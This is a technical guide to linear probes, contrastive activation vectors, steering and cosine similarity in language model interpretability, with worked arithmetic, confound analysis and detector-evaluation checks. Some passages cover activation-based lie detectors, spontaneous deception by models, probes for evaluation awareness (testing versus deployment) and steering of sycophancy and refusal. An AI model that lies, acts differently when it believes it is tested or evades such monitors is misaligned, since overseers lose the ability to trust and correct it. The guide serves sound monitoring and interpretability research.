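# Choosing between probes, contrastive activation vectors, steering and cosine similarity in language model research

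## What the four methods compute

A large language model computes many intermediate numbers as it predicts what comes next in a text. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent, for example whether they hold the information that a statement is false or that a request is harmful. Much of this work is slow and takes a lot of computation. Linear probes, contrastive activation vectors, steering and cosine similarity need comparatively little of either time or computation. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) needed less than five minutes on one graphics card to compute a vector that shifts a chat model's behaviour.

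Each of the four methods takes a line or two of arithmetic on a model's activations, but they do different jobs. Training a probe and averaging over contrasting texts to get a contrastive vector are both ways of finding a direction. Steering uses a direction that a researcher has already found, and cosine similarity compares two directions. Contrastive vectors and steering are therefore not really alternatives, since researchers often steer with a contrastive vector.

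### From text to vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Almost all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a series of additions to a running total. In each layer, an attention part moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both take a linear projection of the running vector as input and add their output back to it. This running vector, called the residual stream, equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. At the end, the model takes the dot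 product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. A larger product means that token is more likely to come next.

An activation, written h, is the vector in the residual stream at one layer for one token. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model gives 640 activations, so a result about "the model's activations" means little unless the researcher names the layer and the token. The number of coordinates in h ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

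A single coordinate of h usually has no useful meaning on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that no axis is special, because rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore study directions, which are unit vectors v that can point anywhere in the space, and measure how far each activation extends along them.

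### The assumption that a concept is a direction

All four methods lean on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as a sum. If the features of a text are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and each has its own direction W₁, W₂ and so on, then

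h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The hypothesis concerns only how a model stores a feature. A model may need many layers of nonlinear computation to detect that a remark is sarcastic and still store the result linearly. Linear storage is reasonable to expect because a layer begins with a linear operation, so a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in one step, which it could not do if the storage were more complicated.

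A model can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions. An n-dimensional space fits at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues (2022) call this packing superposition. It causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of many others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that features add up linearly and that a linear readout can recover them, and proves that nonlinear decoding can do better than linear decoding.

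Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three ideas that go by the name "linear representation". The first is that the differences between matched items, such as king and queen or man and woman, all lie along one line. The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes a concept without changing others. None of these obviously implies the others. Park and colleagues prove that the three are connected under certain conditions, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that the proof covers only the representation just before the output, while much probing and steering happens in the middle of the network.

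Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues recount results from a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes on the same kind of model distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. So a probe may fail only because the researcher is testing for the wrong concept.

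A study of one concept only requires that concept to be linear enough in the model and layer being studied. Some concepts are not linear. For example, certain models represent the days of the week in a circle.

### Getting a direction

The simplest recipe starts from a contrast set, two groups of texts that ideally differ only in the concept. Run the model on both groups, record the activations, and subtract one average from the other:

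d = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

A contrastive activation vector is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues built theirs from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once ending in "A" and once in "B", took the activation at that final letter, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many questions. Since the two versions differ only in the last letter, the subtraction cancels out the question's topic. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which doesn't need pairs and can use, for example, a group of harmful prompts and a group of harmless ones. The arithmetic is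 the same, because with equal groups the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, but pairing gives cleaner data.

A linear probe gets its direction by training. It assigns each activation a probability that the concept is present,

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w·h is the dot product of the weights w with the activation, b is a constant offset, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the version for many classes, softmax(Wh + b), which reduces to the formula above when there are two. They also note that the training problem is convex, so there are no false optima to get stuck in. Dividing w by its length gives a direction. It generally differs from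 the mean difference, because the probe takes account of how the activations scatter around their averages, and the direction that detects a concept best is often a poor one for steering.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, mostly use a different recipe, applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between paired activations. PCA finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, object that PCA would fail in what should be the ideal case, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, because the differences would not vary at all. This is true of the plain version, but in their recipe for behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues first flip the sign of every second difference, which spreads the differences out along the line they want to find.

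Finally, one can search for a vector by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model produces the desired output. The main distinction in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) is between vectors that need optimisation and vectors computed directly from a few runs of the model.

### Using a direction

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands, and averaged (2, 3) on texts with the concept and (0.8, 1.4) on texts without it. The mean difference is then d = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and the unit direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that a new activation is h = (3, 1).

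*Reading* means taking the dot product v·h, which here is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The same calculation gives 3.6 and 1.6 for the two group averages, so the new activation's value is halfway between theirs. A probe with w = v and its boundary at the midpoint (b = −2.6) would give the new activation a probability of 0.5.

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, giving h + αv, and the later layers compute from the result. With α = 2, the altered activation is (3 + 1.2, 1 + 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6). Its reading is 4.6, and the same probe would now give 0.88. In one example, Panickssery and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model whether people should eat only dessert at every meal. Adding a sycophancy vector at layer 13 produced an answer that this was a great idea, and subtracting the vector produced advice to eat a balanced diet. Papers write the multiplier as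 c, m or α, and they differ in which tokens they steer. Turner and colleagues add their vector at a few positions in the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the prompt.

*Ablation* removes the activation's component along the direction, giving h − (v·h)v. Here that is (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), and the new reading is 0. Ablation is steering with α chosen separately for each activation to bring its reading to zero. A reading of zero does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent. In this example, ordinary texts without the concept have a reading of 1.6, so ablation has pushed the activation's reading well below theirs.

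*Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by both lengths, v·h / (‖v‖‖h‖). Here v has length 1 and h has length √10, about 3.16, so the cosine is 2.6 / 3.16 = 0.82. An activation ten times as long, (30, 10), would have a dot product of 26 with v but the same cosine of 0.82. Researchers mostly use cosine similarity to compare two directions, for instance to check whether a sycophancy vector and a dishonesty vector point the same way.

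| Operation | Formula | Result for h = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) | With v twice as long | With v reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | v·h | 2.6 | Doubles | Changes sign |
| Steer (α = 2) | h + αv | (4.2, 2.6) | Twice the push | Opposite push |
| Ablate | h − (v·h)v | (1.44, −1.08) | No change, if one first rescales v to length 1 | No change |
| Compare | v·h / (‖v‖‖h‖) | 0.82 | No change | Changes sign |

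The fourth column causes confusion because a multiplier doesn't give the size of the change unless the vector's length is also known. The raw mean difference d has length 2, so adding it once is the same as adding the unit vector v with α = 2. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) identifies both conventions in a well-known study of refusal. In that study, Arditi and colleagues added a mean difference at its full length in one experiment and ablated it as a unit direction in another, then reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Neither step is wrong, but the length of the mean difference affects only the addition.

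Yao and colleagues go further and argue that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even when their numbers match. To see why, suppose we change units by doubling the first coordinate of every activation, so that h becomes (6, 1). The mean difference is a difference of activations, so its first coordinate also doubles, taking it from (1.2, 1.6) to (2.4, 1.6). But the probe's first weight must halve to keep the reading at 2.6, so its weights go from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.8). The two vectors used to point the same way, but now their cosine similarity is about 0.81. People do add a probe's weights to activations, but this assumes that the model's own coordinates happen to suit the purpose.

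Any way of computing a direction can be combined with any way of using it. For example, a mean difference can serve as a detector by taking its dot product with an activation and applying a threshold. The name "contrastive activation addition" describes both how the vector is computed and how it is used, but other names are less informative. Panickssery and colleagues describe inference-time intervention, a 2023 method for making models more truthful, as a mean-difference method, while Im and Li describe its vector as the weights of a trained classifier. Readers who want to know what a study did should therefore check how the vector was computed, the layer, the tokens, the vector's length and the operation, rather than rely on the method's name.

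### Scoring a detector

A reading is a score, so deciding whether a text contains the concept requires a threshold. Suppose three texts with the concept score 4.6, 3.1 and 2.0, and three without it score 2.4, 1.6 and 0.5. With a threshold of 2.2, two of the three positives are correctly flagged, but so is one of the three negatives, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 3 removes the false positive and keeps both correct detections.

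AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. In the example, the positive scores higher in eight of the nine such pairs (the exception is a positive at 2.0 and a negative at 2.4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value far below 0.5 usually means a good detector has its sign reversed.

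AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the offset b, the sigmoid and the length of w do not affect it. This lets a researcher compare a trained probe with a raw mean difference on equal terms. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not help the researcher choose a threshold.

### History

Arithmetic on representations predates large language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, on image classifiers, and compared them to thermometers because they take measurements at many points in a network without affecting it. In one network the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Early work on steering found vectors by optimisation; in 2022 Subramani and colleagues ran gradient descent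 separately for each one. In August 2023 Turner and colleagues instead took the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". With a wedding vector, over 90% of completions from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. That October Zou and colleagues grouped such techniques under the name representation engineering, divided them into reading and control, and warned that what works for one may fail for the other. In December Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise. Many later papers cite that work as Rimsky et al., the first author's name at the time.

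## Stating the claim and building the contrast data

A researcher who has computed a sycophancy vector might claim that "the model represents sycophancy at layer 13" or that "this vector makes the model sycophantic." These claims need different experiments, and either could be true without the other. It helps to write the claim down in one sentence before collecting data, along with a result that would disprove it. Most claims in this literature are of five kinds.

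| Claim | Method | Least evidence needed | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information can be read at this layer | Probe, or mean difference used as a detector | AUROC well above 0.5 on new questions, and above what length or wording alone achieves | A classifier that sees only the text's length or answer letter does just as well |
| Two concepts share a direction | Cosine similarity | A cosine well above that of random or unrelated directions, from contrast sets with different formats | The cosine drops to the level of unrelated concepts once the formats differ |
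| Pushing along the direction changes behaviour | Steering | A bigger change than random vectors of equal length cause, in the kind of text the claim is about | Random vectors do as much, or the effect follows the answer letter when the options swap places |
| The model relies on the direction | Ablation | The behaviour weakens on ordinary inputs, more than after ablating random directions, while other abilities survive | The behaviour continues as before |
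| This particular output is a lie, a sycophantic answer or the like | Detector with a threshold | The share of cases caught and the false positive rate, on outputs of the same kind, with the threshold fixed in advance | The detector flags honest answers about as often as lies |

Steering and ablation test different claims, which are easy to confuse. If adding a vector makes a model flatter its users, adding it is enough to cause flattery. The model may also flatter users without relying on that direction, and only ablation, which removes the direction, tests for that.

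Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show why it is worth thinking about which result would refute a claim. They asked a small Llama model whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model almost always answered that it follows, so it got every contradiction wrong. They took the difference between the average activations on successes and on failures, and adding this vector at a late layer raised accuracy on the contradictions to 100%. If the vector had repaired the model's reasoning, it should not have harmed performance on problems the model already solved. Instead, it mostly pushed the model towards answering "contradiction", even for valid inferences, and accuracy on those problems fell from 99.6% to 40.4%.

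The model's successes were all entailments and its failures were contradictions, so the difference between them reflected the label as well as whether the model succeeded. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures by label, but that requires a model that sometimes succeeds on both labels, and this one never succeeded on contradictions.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses closely matched pairs from NormBank, a collection of social norms. The two examples in one pair differ only in the person's role. Cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef.

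Templates make such pairs easy to produce. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used a language model to generate 100 subjects per concept, giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Even these pairs differ in both mood and wording, so a vector built from them might represent the words "happy" and "sad" rather than the moods. Varying the wording from pair to pair helps, because the mood is then the only difference that all the pairs share.

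The negative group defines the concept as much as the positive group does. Subtracting activations on blunt corrections from activations on sycophantic answers gives a vector that includes politeness. Using polite corrections instead avoids this. Regrouping activations from the same texts can also give a different direction. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), one dataset produced a probe for correct against incorrect answers and another for testing against deployment, depending only on how the activations were grouped.

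The format of the pairs also affects the vector's direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours using seven formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors from all seven formats steered about equally well on average, but those built from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. A claim about "the" direction for a behaviour therefore needs evidence from more than one format.

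Braun and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each pair's own difference and the average difference, and found that behaviours with higher similarity were easier to steer. This is a useful check that needs no new runs of the model, but it can't detect a confound, because pairs that all share the same flaw will also have high similarity.

Multiple-choice pairs that differ in a single letter offer the tightest control, but, as *AmbiSteer* (2026) points out, their format differs from the free text that the vector later has to steer. When Gao and colleagues retested published vectors on two Llama 2 models, the refusal vector strongly raised the score for refusing on multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector did the reverse.

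### The answer-letter confound

Suppose a researcher builds a sycophancy vector from multiple-choice questions, reading the activation at the answer letter. By accident, the sycophantic answer is option A in 80% of the pairs, so the other answer is option A in 20%. Let c be what sycophancy adds to the activation, a what the letter A adds, b what the letter B adds, and m everything the two groups share. The group averages are then

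with sycophancy: m + c + 0.8a + 0.2b

without it: m + 0.2a + 0.8b

and subtracting gives

d = c + 0.6(a − b)

So the mean difference d includes 0.6 times the difference between the letters, a − b. This letter part can easily be larger than the concept part, c, because the researcher reads the activation at the letter token. If c has length 1 and a − b has length 5, at right angles to c, the letter part of d has length 3. The cosine similarity between d and the true sycophancy direction, c, is then 1/√10, or about 0.32. A detector that responded only to the letter would still reach an AUROC of 0.80 on new questions with the same imbalance, so an ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem.

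If each answer is option A half the time, both groups contain 0.5a + 0.5b, the letters cancel, and d = c. Assigning the letters at random achieves this only approximately. With n pairs, the leftover multiple of a − b is typically about 1/√n, or 0.14 for 50 pairs. In the example, that leaves a letter part of length 0.7, not much smaller than the concept part. Using every question twice, with the options swapped, is safer because it makes the cancellation exact.

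The calculation assumes that a letter adds the same vector whichever answer it stands for, but real models don't fit this assumption exactly. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the letters for 40 datasets and still found that many vectors worked much better when the desired answer had a particular letter, which differed between datasets. Balancing had removed the letter from the average, but the model's response to steering still depended on it, so it helps to report results separately for each letter.

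Gao and colleagues tested unbalanced data, in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They built the vector from activations read just before the model answered, then kept it fixed and reassigned the letters. Averaged over four models, the vector pushed answers towards the old letters more than towards the old meanings under all five reassignments. Reading the activation earlier, at the end of the scenario and before the list of options, cut the letter effect by 98%. In a fuller test, however, meaning had a larger effect than the letter for one of the four models and for vectors from another dataset of social judgements.

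The same arithmetic applies to any confound, including length, politeness or the presence of a particular word. An easy precaution is to test how well the confound alone predicts the label. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compares its probes with simple classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens.

### Which token to read, and whose text

Contrastive activation addition and representation engineering both read the last token by default, according to the summary of methods in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). But it matters a great deal which text that token ends. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for behaviours such as refusing, flattering or using emoji, and varied only the source of the activations. Reading the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour, before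 any answer, gave an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for averaging over the tokens of an answer that displayed it. They picked the best layer and strength for each source, but the ranking held when they made these choices on separate questions.

Ye and colleagues' explanation is that steering works best with activations that reflect what the model is about to do, and that activations after an answer partly reflect what it has already generated. Activations before the answer also contain a lot that is unrelated to the behaviour, such as the question and the chat format. To remove this, they ran the model again on the same ending without the instruction and examples, and subtracted the resulting activations. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success of mean-based vectors to 86%, compared with 60% for an ordinary negative group, which is good evidence for matching the two sides closely.

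The best token for detection can differ from the best token for steering. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.1-70B mostly worked best on the response tokens, while the best steering vectors came from the last prompt token. For lies that the model told without being instructed to, a probe at that last prompt token was right only 53% of the time. This result comes from a single model, but it fits the results of Ye and colleagues. A sensible default is to take activations from where the behaviour happens for a claim about detection, and from just before it for a claim about steering.

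The researcher must also decide whether to script the text or have the model under study write it. Scripted text is easy to match, because a researcher can write true and false answers of the same length and style. But the model then only processes somebody else's lie, which may differ from choosing to tell one. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their scripted data came from people and other models, and was noticeably terser than what the model under study would write. They also prompted that model to give a truthful and a deceptive response to each question, and used another model to verify the responses. This worked for about 90% of the questions. They note that even these responses aren't fully natural, because prompts induced the lies.

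Lies and honest answers are harder to match when the model writes them, since its lies may be longer or vaguer. One compromise is to develop the direction on scripted pairs and test it on the model's own text.

### Asked for, done and believed

A label such as "deceptive" can refer to what the model was told to do, what it did, or what it believes. If a model is told to lie about the capital of Australia but answers "Canberra", its output is honest despite the instruction. If it answers "Sydney" without being told to lie, the output is false, but it isn't a lie if the model believes Sydney is the capital.

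Labels based on the prompt take no extra work and contain no judging errors, but a probe can score perfectly on them by detecting the instruction. Labels based on behaviour require a person or model to judge the outputs. Luikham labelled instructed deception by the instruction and spontaneous deception by a language model's verdict. On a sample of 120 responses, this judge agreed with a human 85% of the time about fabrication and 82% about omission. Probes trained on the spontaneous cases reached 98% accuracy on the instructed ones, while the best probe trained on the instructed cases reached 89% on the spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that the noisier labels may have helped by making the probe rely less on features of one setting.

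Belief is the hardest property to label. A researcher can also ask each question in a neutral setting and keep only the ones that the model reliably gets right, but this labels the model's behaviour and isn't enough to prove what it believes.

Labels for correctness have a related problem, because a model usually gives the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, separated correctness from probability. They trained some probes on pairs where the correct answer was more probable and others on pairs where the wrong answer was, always using "correct" as the positive label. On the same test questions, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first set of probes beat a baseline that picks the most probable text, and the second set did worse than that baseline.

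They also trained a probe only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. On a set of science exam questions, this probe picked the correct answer 78% of the time in one model, compared with 50% for the baseline. A "correctness" direction may therefore represent which answer the model assigns the highest probability. To support a claim about correctness itself, the contrast data should include as many questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong as questions where it is right.

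### Keeping near-duplicates together

A study needs separate data for finding the direction, for choosing settings such as the layer, and for the final test. Splitting texts at random is a mistake when some are variants of one another. If one version of a question is in the training data and the version with swapped options is in the test data, a probe can do well by using features specific to that question. Every variant of a question should go into the same part of the data, or the same fold in cross-validation.

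Gao and colleagues split NormBank by whole combinations of setting and behaviour, so that a combination such as cooking on a boat appears in only one part. The training set had 10,620 of these combinations and the test set had 1,302. A direct search for duplicates is also useful, because in a looser split of the same data, Gao and colleagues found four test pairs whose two texts were identical but had conflicting labels.

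How you split the data into training and test sets limits what you can claim. If you split by question, good test results show only that a detector works on new questions of the same kind. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to know whether lie detectors work on new kinds of lies, so they trained on half of their lie types and tested on the other half.

### Building contrasts automatically

Writing good pairs by hand is slow. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) automate the process for vectors that steer a model from one word to another. They warn that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format or task framing, and that the vector may then encode these differences instead of the concept.

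Their contrasts work like a guessing game. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", the positive prompt asks the model to guess a word from the clues money, finance, teller and account, and the negative prompt uses money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep both prompts on the same subject, and neither names the answer. GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters then reduce them to about 130:

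- A word check removes lists that contain the answer, a variant or near-synonym of it, or an empty clue such as "thing", as well as pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checks that the clues fit and that the two lists match in subject, style and difficulty.
- A probe tests whether the model's activations distinguish the positive lists from the negative ones, with a minimum AUROC of 0.70.
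- A last step merges near-duplicates.

With all four filters, the vectors scored 1.28 out of 2 for steering sentences towards the target word. Leaving out the probe test reduced this to 0.84, by far the largest drop, while keeping duplicates made almost no difference (1.26). But the probe test keeps lists that the model can tell apart for any reason, including an artefact, so it cannot replace the two checks before it.

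A vector built against "treasury" was also narrow. It worked poorly when the model was about to write "lender", and averaging the vectors for five different source words gave better results.

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to sycophancy, with "honest" as the target and "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep" as the sources. On prompts in which users made leading claims, their vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for honest answers from 0.39 to 1.54, compared with 1.24 for contrastive activation addition. On prompts where agreeing was the right response, their vector caused less needless disagreement than contrastive activation addition (0.30 against 0.62), but more than no steering (0.12). They call these results preliminary. They had to choose the source words by hand, and they switched off the near-synonym check because it was removing useful clues such as "truthful".

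## Detecting a concept and checking the detector

Once the contrast set is ready, building a detector takes five steps: choosing a layer, combining the tokens into one score, fitting a classifier, setting a threshold on separate data, and testing the result on texts from a different source. Each step takes a few lines of code. Checking whether a good score means anything is harder, because a careless procedure can reach an AUROC above 0.8 on data with nothing to detect.

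### Choosing a layer and combining tokens

Linear probes take so little compute to train that researchers can fit one at every layer and keep the best. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, did this for true and false statements in seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Other concepts are easiest to detect at different layers. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, and used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

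Researchers should choose the layer without using the test data, because picking the layer with the best test score inflates that score. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUROC of a useless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 32 independent useless detectors would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, which makes the real inflation smaller, but the bias is always upward. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this bias with nested cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn and chooses the layer using only the other parts.

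A text has one label but many tokens, so a probe has to combine the tokens or choose among them. The simplest options are to read only the last token, average over all tokens, or take the highest token score. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. McKenzie and colleagues compared six such methods on outside datasets, most of them real conversations. The attention probe and two kinds of averaging worked best. Reading only the last token consistently did poorly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. On Wu and Wei's single-sentence statements, however, reading the last token worked better than learning weights over the last 64 positions when there were 100 labels. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights scored 0.025 to 0.046 higher in AUROC.

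In long texts, averaging the token scores can miss a short harmful passage, while taking the maximum can cause false alarms. Suppose harmful tokens score 5 and ordinary tokens score −1. If a harmful request of 100 tokens appears among 10,000 ordinary ones, the average is −0.94, almost the same as the −1 of harmless text. The maximum would catch the request easily, but a single ordinary token with an unusually high score would also set off the detector. If each ordinary token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, a harmless text of 100 tokens causes a false alarm 1% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens 63% of the time.

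In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. One of their maximum-based probes missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Their compromise averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

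### Fitting the classifier

For the trained probe, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, give a recipe that suits most studies. First rescale each coordinate of the activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, computing both from the training data only. Then find the weights w and offset b that minimise

average prediction loss + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. You can choose λ by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data. You can then refit on the training and validation data together. Dividing each refitted weight by its coordinate's standard deviation converts the weights back to the model's own coordinates, which matters if the direction will later steer the model.

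The penalty is necessary because activations have thousands of coordinates and a study may have only a few hundred examples. With more coordinates than examples, some plane usually separates the training groups perfectly. Without a penalty, making a separating w longer then keeps lowering the loss, so no finite w is best.

A mean-difference classifier needs no tuning, since its boundary lies halfway between the two group averages. Gao, Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on six models and six datasets. With the layer chosen on validation data, a logistic probe with a tuned penalty (λ) averaged 86.6% accuracy. A logistic probe with a fixed penalty scored 3.1 points lower, and the mean difference scored 4.0 points lower. Most of the trained probe's advantage therefore came from tuning λ, and without that step it beat the mean difference by less than a point.

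### When a larger probe is worth its cost

Wu and Wei also tested a probe that reads every layer at every token. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for a probe that reads one token at one layer. With 32 labels, the small probe scored higher at every model size, by up to 0.28 AUROC. The large probe began to score higher at about 10,000 labels on the three largest models and about 30,000 on the rest. With a million labels, it scored 0.08 higher on the smallest model and less than 0.005 higher on the two largest.

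Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not help either. With a million labels, it changed the AUROC by −0.001 on average. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on all layers joined together was about as good as one on a single layer 80% of the way through the model, and that a small neural network did worse when given all the layers.

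Reading many tokens can help a probe a great deal when the evidence appears at only a few of them. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from activations during its written reasoning. An attention probe was right 88% of the time and a linear probe 32%. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, which suggests that memorising does not explain the 88%.

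A study with a few hundred labels and short texts should therefore start with a probe on one token's activation, or on the average across tokens, at one layer. A larger probe makes sense with 10,000 labels or more, or when the relevant tokens could be anywhere in a long text. For long texts, the probe's design may matter more than its training data. Kramár and colleagues also fixed the attention probe's failures on long prompts by training it on long prompts, but this raised the training cost 22-fold, and their windowed probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

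### Testing on a different distribution

Detectors do much worse on texts from a new source. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on a 29th. The best design averaged an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on new examples from the training datasets. With a fixed threshold, accuracy varied far more across the held-out datasets (standard deviation 0.25 to 0.30) than across ordinary folds (about 0.01). A single outside test set can therefore make a detector look far better or worse than it is, and two or three are much more informative.

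A probe can fail on data from a new source even when the model still represents the concept. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These often failed on a new kind of task, yet fresh probes trained on that task worked well. The activations still contained the information but encoded it differently. This is evidence against a single general direction for the concept, but a few examples from the new setting may be enough to repair a detector. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes by adding 32 such examples.

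### Five checks

| Check | What the researcher does | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole questions held out | Keeps every version of a question in the same fold | The probe has learned features of particular questions | A confound that runs through all the questions |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure, many times | The procedure produces good scores from noise | Any confound, because shuffling also breaks its link with the label |
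| Positive control | Runs the same procedure on a concept that is certainly readable | A bug, or a badly chosen token or layer, hides a real signal | Low sensitivity, if the control is too easy |
| Text-only baseline | Trains a classifier on the words, without activations | The probe adds nothing to what the wording gives away | Cues in the text that word counts don't capture |
| Control task | Gives each word, or each position, a fixed random label | The probe is flexible enough to memorise | A confound in the real labels |

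Researchers can hold out whole questions with a standard scikit-learn function, StratifiedGroupKFold, which keeps all examples from a question in the same fold and the label proportions similar across folds. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this function.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows why shuffled labels are not enough by themselves. Its probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 10.6%, about the level of guessing. But a classifier that only counted words reached 54.6%, so the activations contributed nine points of the 53-point gap between the probe and the shuffled-label result.

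The usual word-count method is TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and gives less weight to words that are common across texts. A logistic regression on these numbers is the same kind of classifier as the probe, with words in place of activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains four text-only classifiers on the same folds as the probe, using words, word pairs, short character sequences and length. It compares the probe with the best of these, which was the one using character sequences. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a prompt-text classifier and a guess of the most common label.

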